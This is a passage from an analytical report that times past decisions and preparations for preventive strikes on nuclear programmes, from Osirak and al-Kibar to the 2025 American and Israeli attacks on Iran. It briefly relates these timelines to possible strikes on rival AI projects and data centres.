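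Bush might well have refused to strike even with high confidence in all four findings. Rice and Gates objected to the consequences of a strike, which better intelligence would not have changed. Zenko thinks Bush's main concern was the risk to American interests if he attacked another Muslim country. Bush also wrote in his memoir that bombing Syria without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*. Still, the "low confidence" assessment made the case for a strike much harder to win. After Iraq, any president who bombed Syria despite that assessment would have had to defend the strike to Congress.

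More time would probably not have produced the missing evidence. The nuclear expert David Albright told Makovsky five years later that nobody had yet found a plutonium plant, though Syria had not let anyone look for one. A government that waited to find one before striking would have let the reactor start. Missing evidence lengthens a decision only if leaders expect to find it, and here the CIA's doubt mostly affected which way the decision went rather than how long it took.

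Israel had not found the plant either. But Olmert's government regarded a secret plutonium reactor in Syria as intolerable whatever else Syria had built, so it needed to know only whether Syria had such a reactor, and the CIA had concluded with high confidence that it did.

### Barak and the cabinet

Olmert now had to persuade his own ministers, because an Israeli prime minister needs the security cabinet's approval for any action that could lead to war. Barak, who had replaced Peretz as defence minister in June, was a former prime minister and chief of staff, while Olmert had spent much of his military service writing for an army magazine and had just led an unpopular war.

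Barak agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but wanted to go more slowly. He asked for more time to prepare the northern front in case Syria retaliated, and for alternatives to the air strike. According to Wertman, Barak and Yadlin both favoured a raid by special forces. Barak also told the cabinet that Israel could bomb the reactor shortly after it started without contaminating the Euphrates. If he was right, Israel had longer to act than Olmert thought, but few of his colleagues wanted to test the claim.

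Olmert suspected that Barak had another motive for delay. An official inquiry into the Lebanon war would report around the end of the year and might force Olmert out, which would let Barak lead the attack himself. Barak told Ynet that this was a fabrication and that he had only wanted proper planning. Wertman thinks Barak did the right thing. As a defence minister who had planned many operations, Barak had good reason to question a plan that might determine whether war broke out. But by late summer the reactor was close to starting up, which made his calls for delay harder to defend.

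Olmert briefed several of the ministers separately at his home, and each signed a promise of secrecy. About half a dozen cabinet meetings followed over five weeks. The meetings took that long partly because ministers were voting on whether to risk war with a country whose missiles could carry chemical warheads to any part of Israel.

The armed forces had been preparing since before these arguments began. In June, while Bush was still deliberating, Israeli special forces went within a mile of the reactor to photograph it and collect soil. The air force was confident it could destroy the building and, unlike the planners of the Osirak raid, did not have to wait for aircraft with enough range. The harder task was to avoid a war, and planners compared a large air attack, a small one and a ground raid with that in mind. Dagan argued that Assad would not retaliate if Israel kept quiet, because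 retaliating would mean admitting that he had built an illegal reactor. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the army gave similar advice, so the planners leaned towards the small attack.

Israel also had to be ready in case Dagan was wrong. That summer the ground forces trained for war with Syria, but only in battalions and brigades, because larger exercises might have alarmed Damascus. Only a few senior officers knew the reason for the training. This secrecy let the army prepare before the cabinet voted, with less risk of alerting Syria.

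### The start-up date and the leak

As at Osirak, Israel wanted to strike before the reactor was fuelled, this time because bombing it afterwards could have contaminated the Euphrates. A Syrian bomb was further away. The New York Sun's *CIA Chief Says Syria Reactor Could Make Two Bombs* reported Hayden's later estimate that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of starting. Syria would still have had to extract that plutonium.

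The best clue to the start-up date was the pipes that Syria laid to the river in the spring of 2007 for a large cooling system, which Hayden described in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). Wertman says that Israel inferred in June that the reactor would start in about three months, around September. By late summer the CIA thought it could be close to operating. In a video released later, American intelligence judged that operations could have begun at any time but that weeks or months of further testing were likely. Israel may therefore have had some time left in September, but it could not count on it.

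The air force also wanted to attack before the winter weather, and Israel had to strike before Assad learned that it knew about the reactor. If he found out, he could bring in air defences or, as several American officials feared, put a kindergarten on the site. Every consultation made a leak more likely. Katz estimates, according to Doran, that about 2,000 people knew of the reactor by the time of the strike.

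In early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew of a Syrian military reactor, and the cabinet concluded it could wait no longer. The question probably brought the attack forward by days or weeks at most, since Olmert's chief of staff had already told the White House on 1 September that preparations were almost complete. But it ended any chance of the longer delay Barak had wanted.

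The security cabinet voted for the attack on 5 September. Avi Dichter, the public security minister, was the only member who didn't vote in favour. He abstained according to Makovsky and voted against it according to the television report. The cabinet left the method and date to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Right after the meeting, Ashkenazi recommended the small air attack for that night, and all three agreed.

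Four F-15s and four F-16s flew up the Mediterranean coast and then east along the Syrian–Turkish border. They bombed the reactor between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m. Makovsky writes that they took off just before midnight, but the Jewish Chronicle reports that they left at 10:30 p.m. and flew for nearly two hours, which fits the long route better. Syria did not retaliate, and Hayden later admitted that Dagan had read Assad correctly and his own analysts had not.

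Israel could have acted sooner. Without the 86-day wait for Washington, the time from Olmert's briefing to the order would have been 95 days instead of 181. That is only a rough minimum. The Friday meetings and the June reconnaissance took place during the wait and would have been needed anyway, but Israel might have shortened the 54 days after Bush's refusal, some of which it spent watching the weather and Syrian troop movements and winning over Barak. When the leak threatened, the vote, the order and the take-off all came within a day, but the planning was already done.

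### One body of evidence, two decisions

From April onwards the two governments had largely the same evidence about the reactor and shared their analysis of it.

| | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First senior leader informed | 8 March 2007 | 18 April 2007 |
| Time to a decision | 181 days, to 5 September | 86 days, to 13 July |
| Decision | to strike | not to strike |
| Preparation | alongside the deliberations | study of options |
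| Flight to the target | about two hours at most | none |

The Americans reached their decision in less than half the time, so slowness does not explain Bush's refusal. He and Olmert disagreed about how much danger each country could accept. Syria was Israel's neighbour and enemy, but for the United States it was a distant problem that came up during two wars. Hayden recalls Bush concluding in June that the reactor posed no imminent danger. Bush was right by the classic test for preemption, as Spector and Cohen also find, because Syria was still some way from having the material for a bomb. Israel's leaders instead judged the danger by when the reactor would start up.

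The two decisions were not independent, which weakens the comparison. Olmert had told Bush in June that Israel would attack if the United States did not, and Hayden was "pretty comfortable" that Israel would, so Bush could refuse without much fear that Syria would end up with a working reactor. If Israel had been unable to reach al-Kibar, Bush might have reconsidered in August, with the start-up only weeks away, and it is hard to say what he would have done.

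## Strikes that were considered and dropped, 1963 to 2012

Osirak and al-Kibar show how long Israel took to strike on two occasions. These cases do not include governments that deliberated until it was too late, or governments that considered an attack and decided against it, as Bush did over Syria. Timing only completed strikes therefore creates a selection problem, because it excludes the slowest governments.

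Suppose five governments need 3, 6, 9, 18 and 24 months to decide on and prepare a strike, and each has 12 months in which a strike would work. The first three strike in time. A historian who studies only those three finds an average of 6 months, although the average for all five is 12.

Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a government can refuse quickly. The 86 days Bush took to refuse are weak evidence of how long he would have needed to agree.

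### How often governments have considered it

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in states that did not yet have the bomb. Most were part of larger wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on Iran's power station at Bushehr. Writing around 2012, he describes only the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar as "bolt from the blue."

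He also lists attacks that governments seriously considered but never made. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. If each pair of attacker and target counts once, he lists about ten such cases, compared with two raids that were carried out without warning. The true number of dropped plans is probably higher, since governments have good reason to keep them secret.

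*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tries to record every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, to delay a bomb, including attacks made during wars. Using statistical tests, Fuhrmann and Kreps found three predictors of an attack or serious consideration of one: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign policy interests. In 2020 other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. That confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test the harder judgement of which discussions counted as serious.

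Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Some individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann writes that military risks helped dissuade Washington from bombing China and North Korea, and that India feared condemnation if it attacked Kahuta. Perhaps a severe threat leads a government to consider an attack whatever the risks, and the risks matter more when it decides whether to go ahead.

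Fuhrmann and Kreps recorded whether states considered or carried out attacks, but not how long their leaders deliberated. Their data can help predict which states might strike. The length of deliberations has to come from histories of particular cases.

### China, 1963 to 1964

On 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, told the CIA's director, John McCone, that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials went much further than talk, although Bundy later dismissed the discussions that followed as nothing more.

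In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda and blockade to air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic", partly because China might retaliate. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

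Washington therefore spent months looking for a partner. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, and Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman tried the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July. Neither was interested. Khrushchev replied that a China with nuclear weapons would be more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou without losing the planes. He did not want another operation like the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

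Meanwhile, on 31 July, the Pentagon had asked the chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear sites with conventional bombs. They finished it in mid-December. The plan needed so many flights that the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Their work suggests that planners may need about four and a half months to prepare an attack on a group of distant and poorly known targets, though nobody seems to have been rushing them.

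The strike planning also relied on a mistaken view of China's programme. China was making its first bomb from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, a plant that American analysts thought was far from ready. They assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In the autumn of 1963 a Taiwanese pilot tried and failed to photograph Baotou in infrared to find out whether the supposed reactor was running, because bombing a running reactor was thought unacceptable, as it later was at Osirak.

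The case for attacking weakened as officials examined it. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in October 1963 that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious. In April 1964 he finished a study of direct action, concluding that the threat did not justify serious political damage or high military risks. An attack might miss unknown facilities, and China would probably rebuild underground in only four or five years. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. This was the most detailed civilian analysis of the idea so far, and it came more than a year after Kennedy's warning. Kennedy was dead by then. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, received a summary of the main conclusion but may never have seen the study itself.

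On 15 September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked American attack. He was running as the peace candidate in an election seven weeks away. Bundy approached Dobrynin again ten days later, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The decision not to strike came 614 days after Bundy's conversation with McCone. By then an attack would probably have been too late to stop the test. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in mid-January 1964, about a month after the chiefs finished their plan, and Chinese workers had assembled a complete device on 19 August. A week later, American analysts judged that China would not test until after the end of the year. Burr recounts in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that Allen Whiting, the State Department's China specialist, disagreed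 because he thought the Chinese would hardly have put up a test tower unless a test was coming.

Better intelligence might not have changed the outcome. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), a note of a lunch on 15 September, reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw little policy value in knowing the exact test date, because he knew of no political action he would take. The United States deliberated past the point where a strike could have prevented the first test, without realising it, and then decided against a strike for other reasons. The case could reasonably be classed as either a slow decision or a refusal.

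### North Korea, 1994

The crisis over North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon moved much faster. The North began unloading spent fuel without international inspectors present on 14 May 1994, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat*. The fuel contained plutonium that the North could extract for bombs. On 2 June the IAEA told the United Nations that the rapid unloading was damaging its inspections.

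American preparations had started earlier. William Perry, the defence secretary, and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter later wrote that they had spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for war, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002). They had readied plans to strike the nuclear facilities and to mobilise hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably follow. On 14 June, only a month after the unloading began, Perry went over a plan for a surprise attack on the reactor with his commanders, according to The Daily Beast's *The Last Korean Meltdown*.

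Fear of North Korean retaliation was the main obstacle, and South Korea would have suffered most of it. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2014), the South's defence minister warned Perry in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out". A single reactor was a much easier target than China's scattered plants, but striking it might have required the United States to be ready for a full war. Much of the preparation time therefore went into defending South Korea.

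On 16 June Perry was briefing President Bill Clinton on that defence when an aide called the diplomat Robert Gallucci away to take a call from former president Jimmy Carter, who was in Pyongyang on an unofficial visit. According to PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted*, Carter said North Korea would let inspectors back if the United States agreed to continue negotiations. Some of those present thought this wasn't enough, but Carter was about to announce it on CNN. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* describes the call as ending consideration of the military options. By late afternoon Gallucci was telling reporters that the United States welcomed the North's assurances, and a formal agreement later ended the crisis for a time.

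Carter called only 33 days after the unloading began. This suggests a government can come close to deciding on a strike within weeks if it has already spent months preparing. But the meeting Carter interrupted was about defending South Korea, not about whether to bomb Yongbyon. Perry later said the administration had been prepared to risk a war. Clinton might still have refused to start one, or first spent weeks on sanctions and talks with Seoul.

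### Israel and Iran, 2010 to 2012

By 2010 Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Barak, his defence minister, were considering an attack on Iran's nuclear programme. The Israeli television programme *Uvda* reported in November 2012 that, at the end of a meeting with senior ministers in 2010, Netanyahu told Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Dagan, still head of Mossad, to raise the forces' readiness to "P-plus", the level for an approaching strike. Both men objected. Dagan said the security cabinet had to approve such a step, and Ashkenazi feared that the preparations might themselves set off a war. The forces did not go to P-plus.

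Barak and Ashkenazi's camp disagreed about the reason. Barak told *Uvda* that Ashkenazi had said the army was not yet capable of the operation. People close to Ashkenazi replied that he had got the army ready but thought an attack would be a mistake. The difference matters for timing, because more training can make an army capable but may not persuade a general who opposes the attack.

In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that a new chief of staff confirmed in 2011 that the military could carry out the attack, but two ministers, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, then turned against it. In 2012, he said, the planned timing clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak had an interest in showing that he had meant to attack. Some observers suspected that he and Netanyahu were partly bluffing, to frighten other governments into harsher sanctions. If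 so, they did not spend all of the two years deciding whether to strike.

Iran was also a harder target than Iraq or Syria. Fuhrmann notes that each of those countries had one main facility whose loss would cripple its programme, while an attacker in Iran would probably have to destroy several, including enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom. The plant near Qom, Fordow, was inside a mountain. Barak warned of a "zone of immunity", which Iran would reach once it had moved so much of its work underground that an Israeli attack could no longer stop the programme. Israel let that deadline pass but attacked Iran in 2025. The 2012 deadline may have been too early, or Israel may have come to accept a strike that achieved less.

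### What the dropped cases do to an average

The 181 days before Olmert's strike on al-Kibar and the 217 to 233 days before Begin's strike on Osirak don't cover the same stages, but anyone who averaged them would get roughly 200 days and might take that as the normal time for a government to decide.

That average depends heavily on how the dropped cases are treated. Counting the American debate over China as "more than 614 days" and Israel's debate over Iran as "more than two years", since neither had produced an order by then, would raise the estimate. It would also assume that both governments would have struck if given more time, which was probably untrue of Johnson. It makes more sense to estimate separately how likely a government is to strike at all and how long it takes if it does. Completed strikes help only with the second estimate, and they bias it in both directions. They make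 it too low by leaving out governments that were too slow, and too high by including months that Begin and Olmert took only because they didn't have to act sooner.

None of the three targets had a large nuclear arsenal that it could deliver. China had no bomb until the day of its test, North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two, and Iran had none. Fuhrmann mentions that some Americans considered attacking the nuclear-armed Soviet Union in the 1950s and that the Soviet Union considered attacking nuclear-armed China in 1969, but neither attack took place. A government that wanted to bomb an American or Chinese AI project today would have to persuade its ministers to risk nuclear retaliation, and none of the decision times recorded here includes time spent on that argument.

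## Standing plans, weapons and rehearsals: American preparation against Fordow, 2009 to 2025

In June 2025 American bombers attacked Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain that had worried Barak in 2012. The first bombs fell about 18 hours after take-off. The United States had been preparing for that attack for more than 15 years, and it had finished nearly all of the slow work before President Donald Trump had to decide whether to order the strike.

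### Two officers and a mountain

Iran began building Fordow in 2006, about 60 miles south of Tehran. In 2009 an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, saw photographs of and secret intelligence on a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this account four days after the 2025 raid on Fordow, in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Gen. Dan Caine* (2025).

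The officer's task was to understand the site, and a second officer soon joined him. They watched Iran dig the tunnels and studied the geology, the weather, the discarded rock and the origin of the building materials. They also kept track of the ventilation shafts, the electrical systems and every piece of equipment that went in or out. The Americans seem to have learned a good deal of what they needed by watching, whereas the Israeli planners of the Osirak raid had learned much of what they needed from the reactor's blueprints.

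Caine said the two officers knew from the start what the plant was for. Yet as late as March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran's supreme leader had not approved a bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'15 Years of Incredible Work'*. The planners could be confident about what the plant made possible while their government was still unsure what Iran would do with it. Military planning can begin once planners know what a plant makes possible, which is one reason it can start so long before a decision to strike.

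### A bomb older than the study

According to Caine, the officers realized that the United States had no weapon that could destroy Fordow, so they began working with industry to develop one. This was the GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb that drives deep into the ground before it explodes. The Department of Defense's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site Was 15 Years in the Making* (2025) also dates the bomb's design to about 15 years before the raid.

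Work on the bomb began around 2004, before Iran started digging at Fordow. Parsch (2024), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, traces the programme to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the existing bunker-busting bombs proved too weak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delivers first batch of 30,000-pound bombs to Air Force*, a Pentagon advisory panel found the next year that 2,000-pound bombs did little damage to tunnels even when they skipped straight into the entrance. The panel recommended a new weapon that could set off several thousand pounds of explosive against a tunnel complex.

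In March 2007 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency exploded one of the new bombs in a test tunnel in New Mexico. It had been planning the test for nearly three years, according to its *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007). Flight tests followed from 2008 to 2010. By the time the officer entered the vault, his agency already had an experimental bomb for attacking tunnels in general.

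His study may still have changed the programme. In 2009, as concern about Iran and North Korea grew, the Pentagon declared an "urgent operational need" to speed up development. Boeing won the contracts to fit the bomb to an aircraft. In February 2010 the programme moved to the Air Force as a "Quick Reaction Capability", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015). The first bombs arrived in September 2011. Development and an order of 20 bombs together cost about $314 million.

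The last part of the work took roughly two years, even though it was treated as urgent and built on about five years of earlier development. A government that discovered a buried target before it had started developing such a bomb would probably have needed much longer than two years.

However, 15 years greatly overstates the minimum. The Air Force had its first bombs at about the time Fordow is believed to have started enriching uranium, in late 2011, and a president could have ordered an attack with them then, though it might have been less likely to work than a later one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* lists test drops from B-2 stealth bombers in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and four more in 2017 to check a set of modifications. The Pentagon has also shown video of a test in December 2020. Outsiders can't easily judge how much these improvements mattered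 against Fordow, so the date the United States became ready can only be placed between 2011 and the early 2020s.

Officials celebrating a successful raid have a reason to describe its history as one long effort against one target. Trump went further and said that pilots had rehearsed the mission for 22 years, according to FLYING's *Trump*. The first rehearsal would then have been in 2003, three years before Iran began building the plant. Perhaps he meant long bombing missions in general.

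### Modelling, tests and crews

The planners also had to work out how to use the bomb. Caine called this weaponeering, which means choosing the weapon and fuse setting that will do the intended damage to a particular target. Each bomb dropped on Fordow had its own impact angle, final heading and fuse setting. A longer fuse delay lets the bomb travel deeper before it explodes.

The planners chose two ventilation shafts as the way in and assigned six bombs to each. The first bomb would knock off the shaft's concrete cap. The next four would go down the shaft at more than 1,000 feet per second and explode inside the complex. The blast and the sudden rise in air pressure would then travel through the open tunnels and wreck the equipment. The sixth bomb was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed.

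A plan like this depends on knowing where the shafts lead and what is at the bottom, and the years of watching helped with that. It also depends on predictions that nobody could check at Fordow itself. DTRA relied on computer models, and Caine said that early in the programme the agency was secretly the country's biggest user of supercomputer time. It supplemented the models with hundreds of test shots and many full-scale drops on realistic targets.

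B-2 crews also had to be able to fly for a day and a half without landing. Jaffe's *For B-2 pilots, a 37-Hour nonstop mission to Iran and back* reports that each pilot had spent at least 24 hours straight in a simulator in earlier years, and that they "most likely" practised on a simulated target resembling Fordow in the days or weeks before the raid. WHIO reported that Robert Spalding, a retired general and former B-2 pilot, said he had helped write the original mission plan years earlier. But the crews' two bomb wings went from planning to execution in "just weeks", according to Hastings (2025) in *SecAF, CSAF visit Whiteman AFB following Operation Midnight Hammer*.

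### Planning before a crisis and during one

*Joint Planning*, the American armed forces' planning manual, uses "contingency planning" to mean planning that staffs do outside a crisis, when outside events generally don't dictate the timetable. Crisis planning responds to events and is almost always short of time. The older terms were "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning, but the 2017 edition dropped them because both kinds of planning follow the same process.

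That process has seven steps. The staff starts planning, analyses the mission, develops several possible courses of action, tests them in war games, compares them, obtains approval for one, and writes the plan or order. Staff planning for a contingency can take as long as the problem requires, but in a crisis they have to finish while the plan is still useful. According to the manual, staffs often do parts of the work at the same time to speed it up.

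How long each kind takes therefore depends on the case. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs took about four and a half months to plan an attack on China's nuclear sites. In 2025 Caine said that the operation against Iran had gone from strategic planning to execution in "a matter of weeks" (Iran Watch, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, 2025). The staff in 2025 already had a suitable bomb and knew their target far better than the chiefs had in 1963.

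For each course of action, the commander is supposed to set out the costs, including casualties, the risks, the forces and resources needed, a timeline, and the chance of success. Planners also have to estimate how long everything would take, from the first decision to commit forces through mobilization and deployment to the attack itself. A contingency plan written for one named target counts here as a standing plan. Because it includes an estimate of the time still needed before an attack, leaders who have read it know roughly how late they can decide, and some may wait longer as a result.

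Standing plans go out of date because the enemy may move air defences, dig deeper or rebuild, and the attacker's own aircraft and bases change. The manual tells commanders to keep assessing their plans as conditions change, and the defence secretary can send a plan back to any earlier stage for revision.

In the days after Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, the Iranians poured concrete over Fordow's ventilation shafts. The Americans learned the dimensions of the new caps and adjusted the attack to remove them, all in little more than a week at most. The change was small, because the shafts were still in the same place and led to the same halls. If Iran had dug new shafts and filled in the old ones, the planners might have had to model the attack again.

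Conditions can also change in the attacker's favour in ways that planners could hardly have counted on years earlier. Caine said the American force took advantage of Israel's work over the previous week and a half to open up the approach routes.

Bombs also become outdated as enemies dig deeper. The Pentagon plans to replace the GBU-57 with the Next Generation Penetrator, according to DefenseScoop.

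### How a standing plan saves time

Only preparation that is unfinished when leaders accept a threat can delay a strike. Suppose a president has accepted that a buried plant is dangerous, needs 10 days to decide what to do, and has bombers that can reach it within a day. If the country needs two years to get a suitable bomb, the strike comes after 730 + 1 = 731 days. The 10 days of deliberation add no delay because engineers are working on the bomb at the same time.

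Now suppose that the bomb exists and the crews know the target, but the air force needs three weeks to position tankers and escorts. The strike comes after 21 + 1 = 22 days, and preparation still causes the delay. If commanders have positioned the aircraft in advance, the total falls to 10 + 1 = 11 days, 10 of which the president spends deliberating.

The United States was close to this last position in June 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the plan had taken "months and weeks of positioning and preparation" so that the forces would be ready when the president called. That remark, Caine's "matter of weeks" and the official 15 years can all be true if they describe different parts of the work.

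| Work | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the bomb, up to first delivery | 2004 to September 2011 | about 7 years |
| The urgent part of that development | 2009 to September 2011 | roughly 2 years |
| Studying Fordow | 2009 to June 2025 | more than 15 years |
| Planning and positioning for the raid itself | 2025 | weeks to months |
| Adjusting the attack to the concrete caps | June 2025 | days |
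| Flight to the target | 21 June 2025 | about 18 hours |

Seven B-2s left Missouri at about midnight on the night of 20–21 June, while other bombers flew out over the Pacific as decoys. The first bombs hit Fordow at about 6:40 p.m. Eastern time, and within 25 minutes American forces had also struck their other two targets, Isfahan and the enrichment plant at Natanz. The flight was roughly ten times as long as the one to Osirak, but it took less than a day. Since the bomb was already built and the forces were in place, nearly all the remaining delay was the time the president took to decide.

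Governments can't prepare this way for every possible target. Two specialists spent more than 15 years on Fordow, and somebody first had to judge that the site was worth the effort. Caine said that other DTRA staff had been studying other targets for just as long, so the United States probably has comparable plans for a number of places. It would not have such a plan for a site it hadn't noticed or a kind of target it had only recently begun to worry about.

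### What the preparation could not settle

Fordow suited this kind of preparation unusually well. Iran took about five years to build the plant and start enriching uranium there, and the plant then stayed in the same place for at least another 13 years. It was therefore still there after the roughly seven years it took to develop the bomb. If Iran had been able to set up a new underground plant every year, American planners would have been studying sites that no longer mattered.

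Even at Fordow, some of what mattered could be moved. Satellite images showed trucks outside the plant in the days before the raid, and independent experts worried that Iran had taken away enriched uranium and perhaps equipment. Hegseth said he had seen no intelligence that anything had been moved. If Iran had moved the uranium, years of modelling the tunnels would not have helped the United States find it.

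A rival's AI project would include both fixed and movable targets. A data centre is a large, fixed building, so planners could study it in advance, much as they studied Fordow. Most data centres would be easier to damage than a plant inside a mountain, so an attacker might not need a new bomb. But the owner could copy the AI models to other sites far more easily than Iran could truck uranium out of Fordow, and the copies might be running before anyone had a plan to strike those sites.

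Preparation also did not settle how much damage the raid would do. In a leaked preliminary report, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts estimated with low confidence that the strikes had set Iran's programme back only by months (CBS News, 2025). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, cited new intelligence that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. On 10 July 2025 a senior defence official said the intelligence agencies were still compiling their full assessment (Vergun, 2025, *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success*).

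The leaked report was meant to help commanders judge whether to hit a target again. Its analysts wrote it about a day and a half after the raid and warned that they needed weeks to collect the necessary data. A government that wanted good evidence before ordering a second attack would also have to fit those weeks into the strike window, and it would need enough bombs. The Americans dropped 14 on Fordow and Natanz. The Air Force had contracted for 20 by 2015 and may have bought more since.

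## Israel's strike on Iran, November 2024 to June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, just over a week before the American raid on Fordow. Netanyahu said that day that he had given the order in November 2024 and had first planned the attack for late April, according to Ynetnews' *Netanyahu*. He didn't give the exact date of the order, so the time from order to attack can only be narrowed to between 195 and 224 days. Begin took about as long to attack Osirak after his cabinet's vote, but his air force was ready for most of that time. Netanyahu's forces weren't ready until about April, and the attack came six to eight weeks after that.

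### Two exchanges of fire in 2024

Iran first attacked Israel directly on the night of 13 April 2024, launching hundreds of missiles and drones. On 19 April Israel destroyed one of the five S-300 batteries that were Iran's most advanced air defences. Ilnai (2025), in *The Israeli Air Force's defining moment that brought Iran to its knees*, reports that some ministers wanted a much stronger response. The army resisted because the air force was not fully ready and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, was still intact.

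Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. On 26 October Israel destroyed the other four S-300 batteries and bombed missile factories. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli officials now believed they could destroy Iran's nuclear facilities almost at will. Netanyahu still held back. The government first wanted to settle its conflicts with Hezbollah, which was firing rockets at northern Israel hundreds of times a day, and Hamas, which held about 100 hostages in Gaza. Officials also felt almost sure that Donald Trump would accept an attack in mid-2025, so they saw no need to rush.

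### The order

Accounts of when Israel began preparing differ mostly because they count from different events. Axios' *Israel's strike on Iran was 8 months in the making* counts from the October exchange. The army claimed more than 12 months of preparation in Israel Hayom's *Operation Rising Lion was in the works for a year, IDF says* (2025), which fits Ilnai's report that serious discussion of a campaign began in March 2024. Netanyahu's order therefore gave a purpose and a timetable to work that was already under way.

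A senior Israeli official later said that Israel had detected nuclear activity in Iran right after killing Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024. That led Netanyahu to order preparations for a strike whether or not the United States took part, according to Israel Hayom's *This was the moment Israel decided to strike Iran without US support* (2025). Netanyahu said he gave the order because he expected Iran to rush towards a bomb once its allies had collapsed.

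Fewer people could now block an attack than between 2010 and 2012. On 5 November 2024 Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who had come to favour staying close to Washington, and replaced him with Israel Katz, a loyalist with little military experience. Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, two former chiefs of staff who had urged caution in April, had left the government in June.

### Finding the targets

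Analysts had identified hundreds of possible targets in Iran by mid-2023, but they had no plan for hitting them by surprise. At the end of November 2024, intelligence and air force officers met for ten hours to work out how to cripple Iran before it could hit back. Military intelligence then assigned about 120 people to the problem, in teams that each covered one category of target, such as nuclear sites, missiles, commanders or air defences.

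The teams first looked for a single "centre of gravity", one thing whose loss would disable Iran. In January 2025 they still had not found one, and they considered telling the government that they could not defeat Iran quickly. In February or March they decided to plan for several centres at once, which proved harder but possible. The plans were ready by April, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Israel's targets included nuclear scientists. Analysts listed Iran's 100 most important, cut the list to roughly a dozen, and compiled a file on each man's work, movements and home (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026, *Killing the 'brain trust'*). Israel had to kill them almost simultaneously, because any who survived the first minutes would hide. Unlike the planners of the Osirak raid, who had to locate a reactor core, Israel's planners had to know where each scientist would be on a particular night.

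### The air plan and the rehearsal

The air force finished its battle plan, "Iron Man", by January and set April as the date for full readiness. In 2024 its aircraft had fired expensive missiles from outside Iranian airspace. The new plan called for 7 to 14 days of continuous bombing with cheap, heavy bombs. Crews would have to fly over their targets to drop them, so they would first have to destroy dozens of air defence batteries.

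A plan on that scale became practical only after Assad fell from power in Syria in December 2024 and Israel destroyed most of Syria's air defences. Israeli fighters could then fly straight across Syria at high altitude and refuel from tankers close to Iran. Netanyahu had given his order before this happened and could not have counted on it.

One night in March 2025, dozens of Israeli fighter jets carrying bombs flew across Syria to its north-eastern tip and turned back. A senior air force official told Ilnai that this was the main rehearsal, held so that the air force could practise the full operation at least once over a comparable distance. He didn't much mind if the Iranians had seen it, since they already knew Israel was preparing.

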